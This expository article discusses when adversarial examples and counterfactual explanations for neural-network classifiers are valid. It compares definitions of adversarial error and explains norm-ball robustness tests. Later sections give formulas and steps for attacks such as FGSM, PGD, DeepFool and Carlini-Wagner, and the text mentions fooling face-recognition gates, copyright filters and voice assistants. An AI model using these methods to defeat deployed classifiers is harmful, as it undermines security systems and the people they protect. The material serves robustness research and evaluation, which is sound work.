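# When adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations for neural networks are valid

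## Two kinds of altered input and the search that finds both

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that shows what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. Adversarial examples come from research on the security and reliability of neural networks, and counterfactual explanations come from research on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. Both start from a real input and usually change it only slightly, and the same calculation can produce either. Whether a counterfactual is valid depends only on the model's output, but whether an adversarial example is valid also depends on what the altered input really shows.

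### Models, labels and distances

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or "grant" and "refuse". Each input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale image or the income and age in a loan application. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual arrangement in a neural network. Layers of arithmetic turn the features into one raw score per class, and a final function, softmax, rescales the scores so that they lie between zero and one and add up to one. The network outputs the class with the highest score, which is called the model label.

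The decision boundary is the line, or in many dimensions the surface, where the model's label changes. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, draws one for a toy lender whose model uses only two features, salary and number of pets. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 is rejected, but would be accepted with €1,000 more in salary or two more pets. Each small step toward the boundary changes the model's score slightly, but the label doesn't change until the applicant crosses it. Search methods therefore use the score to judge whether a step has helped, and check the label only at the end.

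The true label of an input is the class it really has, whatever the model returns. For a picture of a digit, this is in practice the digit that careful human judges read. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) assumes a labelling oracle in order to reason about inputs that nobody has yet judged. The oracle is an idealised judge that returns the true label of any input, or reports that it has none, as with a smudge that isn't a digit. In the paper's experiments, a panel of people stood in for the oracle, and an altered digit counted as having a new true label when more than 70% of them agreed on one. No such panel exists for loans. The natural candidate for an applicant's true label is whether she would repay, which nobody can observe if the lender refuses her.

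The difference between an altered input and its original is the perturbation, and researchers measure its size in three main ways: the largest change to any single feature (written L∞), the straight-line distance between the two inputs when each is treated as a list of numbers (L2), and the number of features changed (L0). These measures can rank the same two perturbations differently. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. If all 784 pixels shift by 0.25, the largest change is 0.25, the straight-line distance is 7 and the count is 784. If only 20 pixels change, each from black to white, the largest change is 1, the straight-line distance is about 4.5 and the count is 20. The first perturbation is smaller by largest change but larger by the other two measures.

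A robustness test uses one of these distances and sets a perturbation budget, ε, the largest perturbation it allows. The inputs within ε of the original form a norm ball around it. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three distances, say that none of them perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

### An altered digit and a refused loan

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started with images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the closest image that the network gave a different, chosen label. For every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to tell from the original by eye. On MNIST, a small network mislabelled every altered digit, although the typical change per pixel was only about 0.06. Random noise more than ten times as strong left the digits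 hardly readable, yet the network still labelled half of them correctly. The errors therefore came from the direction of the perturbation rather than its size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simpler example of why the direction of a change matters so much. The model, which only distinguished 3s from 7s, multiplied each pixel's brightness by a weight and added up the results. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted every pixel by 0.25, using the sign of its weight to choose the direction that moved the total toward the wrong answer. Each shift changed the total only slightly, but hundreds of them together raised the error rate to 99%. They noted that people could still read the digits easily because MNIST pixels record little more than ink or no ink. A 3 altered in this way has the true label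 3 and the model label 7.

Both papers assume that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues argue that changes too small to see do not normally turn one kind of object into another. A shift of 0.25 in every pixel is visible, so there the assumption rests on the observation that people can still read the altered image.

The idea of a counterfactual explanation came instead from work on European data protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discussed what a company owes someone its software has turned down. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that she would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. She learns nothing about the model's parameters, but she can use the explanation to understand the decision, contest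 it if the lender has her income wrong, or try for a better result next time.

Philosophers have long studied statements of this form, "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case". In 1973, David Lewis proposed judging them by looking at the closest possible world in which S holds. Wachter and colleagues adapted this idea, treating the counterfactual that changes as little as possible about the applicant as the best one. They name work by Martens and Provost as their nearest forerunner in machine learning. That work looked for the words to delete from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult".

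They note that a counterfactual explanation describes only what the model predicts, which may not match reality. Suppose the applicant would default even when earning £45,000 a year. The explanation is still correct, because it is a claim about the lender's model, which would have granted the loan at that income.

### The shared objective

Both kinds of altered input can come out of one minimisation:

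minimise over x′:  d(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), desired output)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, and f is the model, whose scores are treated as its output. The first term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two inputs, under a measure the searcher chooses. The second term, the loss, measures how far the model's output on x′ is from the output the searcher wants. The weight λ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance.

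In training, an optimiser adjusts the model's internal weights until the outputs for a fixed set of inputs fit the data. This procedure uses an optimiser to adjust the input instead, while the weights stay fixed. At each step, the optimiser calculates how a slight change in each feature would affect the total, then moves all the features a little in the direction that lowers it.

To see what λ does, suppose a lender's model scores people by income alone and grants loans from £45,000 upward, and let both terms be squared differences in income. For an applicant on £30,000, the minimum with λ = 1 is at £37,500, halfway between her income and the threshold. With λ = 9 it is at £43,500, and with λ = 99 at £44,850. She would still be refused at all three incomes, although each minimises the total for its value of λ. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ step by step until the output is close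 enough to the target, and the searcher then has to run the result through the model to check whether the label has changed.

A λ that is too large also causes problems. When Carlini and Wagner varied this weight on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with values below 0.1. With values above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew because the optimiser moved too quickly toward the target label and did little to limit the distance. They chose the smallest value that works.

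Papers differ on where they put λ. Wachter and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner, and Freiesleben all attach it to the loss. Szegedy and colleagues attached it to the distance, and so do Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) in *Counterfactual Training*, where that term can stand for any property one wants the counterfactual to have. A weight of λ on the loss is equivalent to a weight of 1/λ on the distance, so raising λ in one form has the opposite effect in the other. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, restate the method of Wachter and colleagues with λ on the distance but keep the instruction to increase it until the model reaches the target. In that form, a larger λ keeps the search closer to the original input. The form to keep in mind is the one with λ on the loss, where raising λ gives more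 weight to reaching the desired output.

The objective has no term for the true label. An attacker picks a desired output that is wrong for the original image. That output is guaranteed to be wrong for the altered image too only if the perturbation has not changed the true label, and the minimisation does not check this. Someone who wants an explanation picks the output she would have preferred and does not need the true label.

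The search result therefore depends on the model and the distance measure as much as on the searcher's purpose. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) observe in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that when the standard search is run on image models to find explanations, it tends to return adversarial examples instead. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that for a model with a linear score, and with suitably matched settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues and the attack of Carlini and Wagner return exactly the same point. Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial perturbation a counterfactual by a different name, but Freiesleben disputes that description.

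### Four cases

Altering an input can change the model label, the true label, both or neither. In the table, the original input is a handwritten 3 that the model labelled correctly.

| | True label unchanged | True label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model label changed | Adversarial example, and also a valid counterfactual: a speckled 3 that the model labels 7 | Valid counterfactual, and not adversarial if the model label matches the new true label: a 3 redrawn as a 5, which the model labels 5 |
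| Model label unchanged | Harmless change: a 3 moved slightly to one side, which the model still labels 3 | Invariance adversarial example: a 3 redrawn as a 5, which the model still labels 3 |

The left-hand column holds label-preserving perturbations and the right-hand column class-changing ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call these "nuisance" and "semantic" perturbations in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, which introduced the invariance adversarial example. The speckled 3 shows a model that is too sensitive to changes that do not matter, whereas an invariance adversarial example shows one that fails to respond to a change that does. Tramèr and colleagues produced such an example by altering 20 pixels of a 3, which turned it into a 5, but the models still labelled it 3. An ordinary attack cannot find this second kind of error because it stops when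 the model's label changes, and here the label stays the same.

The table sorts pairs of inputs, so the same altered image can fall into different cells depending on the original image. If the speckled 3 that the model labels 7 was made from a clean 3, it is an ordinary adversarial example. If it was made by redrawing a clean 7, it is an invariance adversarial example, because the true label changed and the model's label did not. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point for perturbations of any size. Tramèr and colleagues limit the perturbation's size, because otherwise the category becomes trivial, and any 8 that the model labels 3 would count as an invariance adversarial example of every correctly labelled 3.

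The cells have a different meaning if the model was wrong about the original input. Carlini and Wagner point out that against a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attacker who may choose the easiest wrong label needs no perturbation for a fifth of the inputs. A counterfactual can also start from a wrong prediction and change it to the right one. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses a reliable applicant, but accepts her when the income on the form is slightly higher. The altered input is a valid counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the model's label has changed to match the true label, which stayed the same.

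With more than two classes, the true label and the model label can both change and still disagree. Suppose someone alters a 3 so that people read a 5 and the model returns 8. The model label has changed, so the altered image is a valid counterfactual, unless the searcher requested a different label. The model is also wrong about what the image now shows, so the image is an adversarial example too, provided the rules of the test permit the perturbation. Jacobsen and colleagues' definition covers this case because it compares the model label of the altered input with that input's true label, not with the label of the original. If the alteration turns the digit into a smudge, the image has no true label. Freiesleben holds that such an input cannot be an adversarial example because the model has nothing to be wrong about. It can still be a valid counterfactual, but it is unlikely to be helpful.

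An adversarial example is valid when the test's rules allow it and the model labels it incorrectly. A counterfactual is valid when the model gives the altered input the requested output or, if none was requested, a different output from the original input's, regardless of the altered input's true label.

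## What makes an adversarial example valid

Papers on adversarial examples often do not compare the model's label for an altered input with the input's true label, because the true label is hard to obtain. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three conditions in the literature for counting an altered input as adversarial. Each compares the model's label with something different, so the same input can meet one condition and fail another.

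### Three conditions

As before, x is the original input and x′ the altered one; h now stands for the model and c for the truth. Then h(x′) is the model label of the altered input and c(x′) is its true label. An altered input within the perturbation budget counts as adversarial

- by prediction change, if h(x′) ≠ h(x): the model labels it differently from the original;
- by corrupted instance, if h(x′) ≠ c(x): the model's label for it differs from the true label of the original;
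- by error region, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the model's label for it differs from its own true label.

The error region is the set of inputs that the model labels wrongly. A valid adversarial example has to meet the error-region condition, because only that condition guarantees that the altered input lies in this set. Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default, and the same three researchers use it in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). All three conditions are still used, for example in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), which also applies them to quantum models.

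A simple example shows how they differ. Suppose each input is a single number. The true class is 1 for inputs of at least 0 and 0 for negative inputs, but the model predicts class 1 only for inputs of at least 0.2, so it misclassifies every input from 0 up to but not including 0.2.

| Original → altered | Model label | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
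| 0.5 → 0.1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5 → −0.05 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.1 → −0.05 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | no | yes | no |
| 0.1 → 0.3 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | yes | no | no |
| −0.1 → 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | no | no | yes |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.1 gives an adversarial example in every sense, because the true label is still 1 but the model's prediction has switched to 0. Moving further, to −0.05, also crosses the true boundary, so the model's prediction of 0 is correct. Under two of the conditions, however, this move still counts as a successful attack.

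The next two rows start from 0.1, where the true label is 1 but the model answers 0. Moving the input to −0.05 leaves the answer at 0, which is correct there. This counts only as a corrupted instance, because the answer differs from the original input's true label. Moving the input to 0.3 instead changes the model's answer to the correct one, as a slightly higher income did for the lender's wrongly refused applicant. This counts only as a prediction change. The last row is an invariance adversarial example, which meets only the error-region condition.

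The conditions agree under two assumptions. The first, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness, is that the model labels the original correctly. Then h(x) equals c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance are equivalent. The second, truth proximity, is that inputs close to the original share its true label. Then c(x′) equals c(x), so corrupted instance and error region are equivalent. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both assumptions are reasonable for images that look alike to people, if the model labeled the original correctly.

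A researcher can ensure initial correctness by discarding the inputs that the model gets wrong. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) includes this condition in its definition, which requires that the model label the original correctly, that it give the altered input a different label, and that the two inputs lie within a set distance of each other. Truth proximity is harder to ensure because checking it requires a labelling oracle.

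*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether the original input x should count as adversarial relative to its neighbour x′. Under the prediction-change condition it should, because h(x′) ≠ h(x) is symmetric. The error-region condition also settles this question, since it counts an input as adversarial only if the model's prediction for that input is wrong, regardless of which input came first.

### How far apart the conditions can be

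Suppose someone corrects the model on the line so that it predicts class 1 from 0 upward, matching the true labels. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can still move the input 0.5 to −0.1. The model correctly changes its prediction to class 0, so it fails under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. If the test inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this perfect model passes under those definitions on only the 40% of inputs that are too far from 0 for the attacker to push across. A model that always predicts class 1 passes on 50% of inputs under the corrupted-instance definition and on all of them under the prediction-change definition. Under the error-region definition, the perfect model passes on every input.

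*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the general result for a budget large enough to cover every possible input. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the best model is then one that always returns the same label, whereas under the error-region definition it is the true labelling function. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) calls these definitions "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball" respectively, and prefers the exact one for theory because the constant one can penalise a model that is never wrong.

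Diochnos and colleagues measured the gap on a problem where they knew the true rule. Each input was a string of 100 random bits, and the true rule had the form "answer yes if these particular bits are all 1". Their learning algorithm began with a rule that required all 100 bits to be 1. For each training example with the answer yes, it removed from the rule the bits that were 0 in that example. But when the true rule named 20 bits, only about one random string in a million satisfied it, so the 7,232 training examples almost never included a yes, and the learned rule kept requiring all 100 bits. This rule was still right about nearly every random string, because the correct answer was nearly always no.

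They then calculated how many bits an attacker must flip, on average, to succeed. To make the model output yes, the attacker must turn on every bit that is 0, which is about 50 bits. To make the model wrong, the attacker only has to turn on the zeros among the 20 bits that matter, which is about 10. The correct answer is then yes, but the model still outputs no. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions therefore made the model look about five times as robust as it was, because they missed invariance errors.

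They can also underestimate robustness. When the true rule included all 100 bits, the learned rule was exactly right and no number of flips could make it wrong, but the same two measures still put its robustness at about 50 flips. The factor of five shouldn't be assumed to hold for image models, since it comes from random bit strings and a learner that had seen very few positive examples. But the experiment does show that using the wrong condition can make a model look either more or less robust than it is.

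### The norm ball in place of the oracle

Most tests nevertheless use the corrupted-instance condition, because the true label of the original input comes with the dataset. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) points out that altered inputs usually have no labels, so the error-region condition can't be measured directly.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains how the norm ball substitutes for human labelling. Ideally, a researcher would test a classifier on any input an attacker might send, but a person would have to label every attack image, which is slow and expensive. The researcher therefore starts from an image with a known label and gives the same label to every input in a norm ball around it. The attacker may search only inside the ball, and any input there that the classifier labels differently counts as an error.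 *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found these rules, with small variations, in well over fifty papers on defences.

The procedure assumes truth proximity for the whole ball, meaning that every perturbation within the budget preserves the true label. If that holds, the test measures real errors. If some perturbations change the true label, the test can fail a model that correctly changes its prediction, as with the move from 0.5 to −0.05, or pass a model that wrongly keeps its prediction, as with the move from −0.1 to 0.1.

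Goodfellow would make ε as large as possible while preserving classes, to test as much of the input space as he can. But a test normally uses one budget for all its inputs, and some inputs can change more than others before their true label changes. On the line, 0.5 keeps its true label under any perturbation of up to 0.5, but 0.1 can lose it with anything over 0.1. A budget that is safe for every input must be small enough for the one closest to the true boundary, which makes it stricter than necessary for most of the others.

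The choice of distance matters for the same reason. Goodfellow added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to an MNIST 4, and it was still plainly a 4. The noisy image was 4.8 from the original in straight-line distance, while the closest pair of different digits he found, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart. A limit on straight-line distance loose enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow changes that turn some 4s into 9s. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the noise was 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits were 0.76 apart, so a limit between these values can allow the noise without allowing one of these digits to be changed into another. Limiting the change to each pixel stops an attacker from concentrating the perturbation on a few pixels to erase or add a whole stroke. But the comparison covers only existing handwritten digits, and an attacker who draws new ones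 may find a closer pair. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always agrees with human judgement would be as hard as finding a perfect classifier.

Goodfellow calls the norm-ball test a toy game, useful for basic research because its rules are clear and it is hard to win. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacking language models, notes that progress has been slow even on this toy problem and argues that the newer problems are harder and less clearly defined.

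### Imperceptible, content-preserving and label-preserving changes

Many papers keep perturbations small for a different reason, so that people will not notice them. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines an adversarial example as "visually indistinguishable" from a natural one. It says this is hard to define rigorously, so it adopts the most popular alternative, a limit on the largest change to any pixel.

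Sen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, surveyed 32 papers on attacks against image classifiers. Of these, 27 papers, each with over 100 citations, measured perturbations by pixel norms, the family of distances that includes the three described earlier. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, about half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

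Sen and colleagues also tested whether norms match human perception. They asked people to increase a perturbation step by step and stop as soon as the picture looked different from the original, and they analysed the answers of the 42 who passed the attention checks. If a norm matched perception, people would stop at the same distance whatever the pattern of the change. With a standard attack pattern on a photograph of a panda, they typically stopped when the largest pixel change reached 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. With a small altered rectangle in the middle of a cat photograph, they typically stopped at 35, although a common classifier misclassified the cat as a lynx from 20 onward. A typical budget of 8 therefore allows some changes that people notice and rules out others that fool the model but that people miss.

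This mismatch matters less for the norm-ball test than it seems to. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that perturbations must be imperceptible. The test is sound as long as the perturbation doesn't change the true label, and even an obvious change can leave a 3 a 3. However, the survey shows that most authors had not established that the true label stayed the same within the budgets they used.

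Gilmer and colleagues asked what attackers of real systems are free to do. They distinguished five sets of rules and looked for a realistic case of each.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | A realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
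| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and a guard |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam with an advertisement in it, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A change that nobody can detect also keeps the content, and a change that keeps the content normally keeps the label. But a change can keep the content and still be obvious. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture or a large border, so the pirate can make such changes as long as the fight remains watchable. A change can also keep the label and lose the content. If a classifier only separates people from dogs, replacing one woman's face with another's keeps the label "person", but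 it would not work for an attacker who wants to post compromising pictures of a particular woman.

Sharif and colleagues see more value in stealth. They argue that adversarial examples are dangerous because people do not recognise them as attacks, whereas guards can stop someone who is visibly wearing a disguise. This is a good argument for the non-suspicious rule, but it does not show that the altered input must be indistinguishable from an original. The guard has no original to compare it with, and a convincing disguise need not resemble the wearer's own face.

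Gilmer and colleagues also tried a content-preserving attack on the strongest MNIST defence of the time, a model built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered the background freely but left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged. The digits remained readable, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Enlarging the norm ball to cover such attacks would not work, because a ball that large would also contain other digits. Sharif and colleagues note a similar problem with small shifts and rotations, which barely alter what a person sees but change almost every pixel value.

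An attacker may not need to alter an input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. That input counts as adversarial under the error-region definition, even with a budget of zero, but not under the prediction-change definition, because the input and the prediction stay the same. Some defences make a model more resistant inside the norm ball but less accurate on ordinary inputs, which leaves it more exposed to this attack. Gilmer and colleagues also discuss the often-cited example of altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, and point out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down instead.

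### Hard cases for the true label

The error-region condition assumes that the altered input has a true label. Freiesleben argues that a model cannot be wrong about a smudge. This holds for a classifier that must choose among ten digits, but many systems can also do nothing. Gilmer and colleagues describe sounds that listeners cannot understand but that voice assistants treat as commands. Such a sound has no correct transcript, but a device that unlocks a door in response has still made a mistake, because it should not have treated the sound as a command. An input without a class can therefore be adversarial, but only if "none of these" is among the correct answers.

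Competent judges disagree about ambiguous images, so *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a contest that leaves them out. Attackers may submit any picture, made by any method, that a panel of people judges to be unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle. A model may decline to answer on an attacker's picture, but it loses if it makes one confident mistake. These rules come close to testing the error-region condition directly, with the panel as the oracle and without restricting attacks to a norm ball. However, they require people to judge the attacks, and they don't specify how a model should treat the pictures that the panel rejects.

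The hardest case is a photograph of a cat that someone alters until everyone sees a dog. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) come close to this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They took a picture of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog and altered it so that image classifiers would label it a dog. Changing the brightness by at most 8 levels out of 255 made it look more like a dog to people too, and larger changes made the effect obvious even when people looked for a long time. They chose this image as an illustration, and their typical images did not fool people who had time to look. But *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations can strongly change the category people see.

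When a photo of a cat is altered until it shows a dog, its true label can be defined by its origin or by its appearance. If the label is what was in front of the camera, it is still "cat", and a model that answers "dog" is wrong, as are all the people who would say the same. If the label is what the picture now shows, "dog" is correct, and the picture is an invariance adversarial example for any model that still answers "cat".

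The case for defining an image's true label by its origin is that people make mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues observe that if human judgement defined the true label, nobody could make an adversarial example for humans. Goodfellow, one of their co-authors, treats human labellers as the best available approximation to the truth about images but not as its definition. His example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading model tagged it only as "material". His family could tell that it was fruit but were not sure which, while he knew it was an apple because he had taken the picture.

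However, the experiment did not depend on origin. Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label of the unaltered picture. They justified using that label by pointing out that people with unlimited time still saw the original animal. In effect, they used careful judgments to correct hasty ones, which is also possible on the appearance reading. Diochnos and colleagues doubt this justification because they find the pictures confusing enough that "I do not know" would be a plausible answer. Elsayed and colleagues accept that fooling careful viewers will require "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

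A stronger objection to using origin to decide the true label is that the model receives only the pixels. An altered cat photograph could in principle match a photograph of a real dog pixel for pixel. The two identical inputs would then have different true labels, and no classifier could get both right. The true label would no longer be a function c of the input, so the error-region condition could not be stated in the form above. A digit edited on a computer also has no physical object whose identity could decide its label. Appearance to careful judges is therefore the better standard for testing an image classifier on its own.

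When testing a whole security system, whether to judge an input by its appearance or its origin depends on what causes the harm. A filter for prohibited pictures is meant to protect people from what they can see. If an attacker alters such a picture until it shows only a landscape, it gets past the filter but no longer exposes anyone to the prohibited content, so appearance is the right standard there too. A face-recognition gate is meant to keep certain people out, so it fails by the standard of origin if it admits a banned person in a mask, even one that would fool every human guard. The classifier may still have described the image correctly. The remedy is to give the system more information than a picture, as phone makers do when they add a depth map of the face to the photograph.

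## How attacks are generated and their limits checked

A norm-ball test needs a program that searches the ball for an input the model gets wrong. A weak search can miss such inputs and make the model look more robust than it is, while a search that strays outside the ball can make it look less robust. A dispute that began in 2024 over a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" involved both mistakes.

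### Attacks with a fixed budget

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient. This is a list with one number per pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The loss here is measured against the correct label y, so the attacker wants to raise it. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

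∇L is the gradient, and the sign function reduces its value for each pixel to +1 or −1. Every pixel moves by the whole budget ε, up where brightening raises the loss and down where brightening lowers it. This is the attack on the 3s and 7s from the first section, with the gradient in place of the model's weights. For that linear model, the step reaches the input with the highest loss in the ball. For a network, it only approximates that input, because the gradient is computed at x and may differ a full step away.

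The approximation was good enough to fool undefended networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which a network of the same kind is trained on attacked digits, and the error rate under the attack fell to 17.9%. But digits altered to fool the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time. An attack aimed at the new network should have done better than one aimed at the original, so the single step probably missed some changes that would have fooled the new network.

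Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for taking many small steps instead. Their method, projected gradient descent or PGD, works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
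4. Clip each pixel back to within ε of its value in the original image, and to the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2, then restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. Four upward steps bring the pixel from 100 to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the program clips it back to 108. Clipping keeps the pixel between 92 and 108 only if the program always measures the change from 100. If it measured from 108 instead, the pixel could go on to 116.

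Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck in poor local maxima of the loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of a few images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended far apart in the ball but at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and trained networks to keep the loss low on the inputs PGD found. They acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss could exist where gradient-based attacks would not find them. Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and it does not carry over to defences that distort the gradient.

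### Attacks that look for the smallest change

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set no budget and looked for the nearest input with a different label. For a linear model the decision boundary is flat, so the shortest way across is straight at it. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point and estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class ℓ:

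distance to ℓ ≈ |f_ℓ(x) − f_s(x)| / ‖∇f_ℓ(x) − ∇f_s(x)‖

Here f_s is the score of the original label and f_ℓ the score of the other class. The numerator is the gap between the two scores, and the denominator is how fast the gap can close per unit of straight-line distance. Suppose the network labels a digit 3, and the 3 scores two points higher than the 8 and one point higher than the 5. If the gap to the 8 closes at four points per unit and the gap to the 5 at one, then the 8 is about 0.5 away and the 5 about 1. DeepFool steps toward the 8, although the 5 has the higher score. It then re-estimates the distances and repeats until the label changes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the result is optimal for a linear model but not guaranteed to be optimal for a network.

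Carlini and Wagner also look for a small change, by minimising the weighted sum of distance and loss given in the first section. They considered seven ways to write the loss. In the version that later software adopted, it compares raw scores, before softmax rescales them:

loss(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z_i is the raw score of class i, and t is the label the attacker wants. With κ = 0, the loss is 2 if the target's score is two points below the highest other score. Once the target's score is the highest, the loss stays at 0 and the optimiser only reduces the distance from the original input. With a positive κ, the target must lead by κ points, which makes the model's mistake more confident but usually requires a larger perturbation.

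The optimiser could still push pixels to impossible values, such as a brightness below zero. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, explains how Carlini and Wagner prevented this. They wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and let the optimiser adjust w.

The one-step attack and PGD search within ε and either find an error or don't. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack return the distance to the error they find, which a tester can then compare with ε. If either finds an error at a distance of 0.4, the nearest error is at most 0.4 away and may be closer.

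### Robust accuracy and what a failed attack proves

A test on n images summarises the results as robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ ( min over x′ in Tᵢ of 1[h(x′) = yᵢ] )

Tᵢ contains the original image i and every altered version that the attacks tried within the budget. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the model h gives the label yᵢ and 0 otherwise, and the image counts as misclassified if h mislabels any version in Tᵢ. This is the corrupted-instance condition because yᵢ is the label of the original image.

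Counting an image as robust only if it withstands every attack makes the test harder. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly. One attack breaks 30 of these, and another breaks 25, including 10 that the first also breaks. Robust accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 65% under the second, but 45% under both combined, because together they break 45 images.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack on this principle, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model, so that nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly:

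- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and raises the usual training loss;
- the same search with a loss based on raw scores, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change, also aimed at nine labels;
- Square, which tries random changes up to 5,000 times per image and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack as a whole has a fixed budget, so an error that FAB finds counts only if it lies within ε.

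A successful attack proves that the model fails the test on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the altered image through the model and checking the label. The model may still fail the test when an attack finds no error, because the search can miss one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, which is the value measured if Tᵢ contained the entire ball.

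A certified defence can supply a lower limit on robust accuracy. One small network on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, is proven robust on 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Most models on the leaderboard have no proof of robustness.

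### Gradient masking

A search that follows gradients can miss errors inside the ball because the gradients are useless, a problem called gradient masking. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found it in undefended networks that they had trained to recognise whether a voter had filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. The task was so easy that some networks gave the correct answer a probability that the computer rounded to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss depends on the difference between that probability and 1, so it was exactly 0, and PGD had no direction to move in. In one network this happened at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles tested. The attack worked again with a loss calculated from raw scores, which do not round off in this way.

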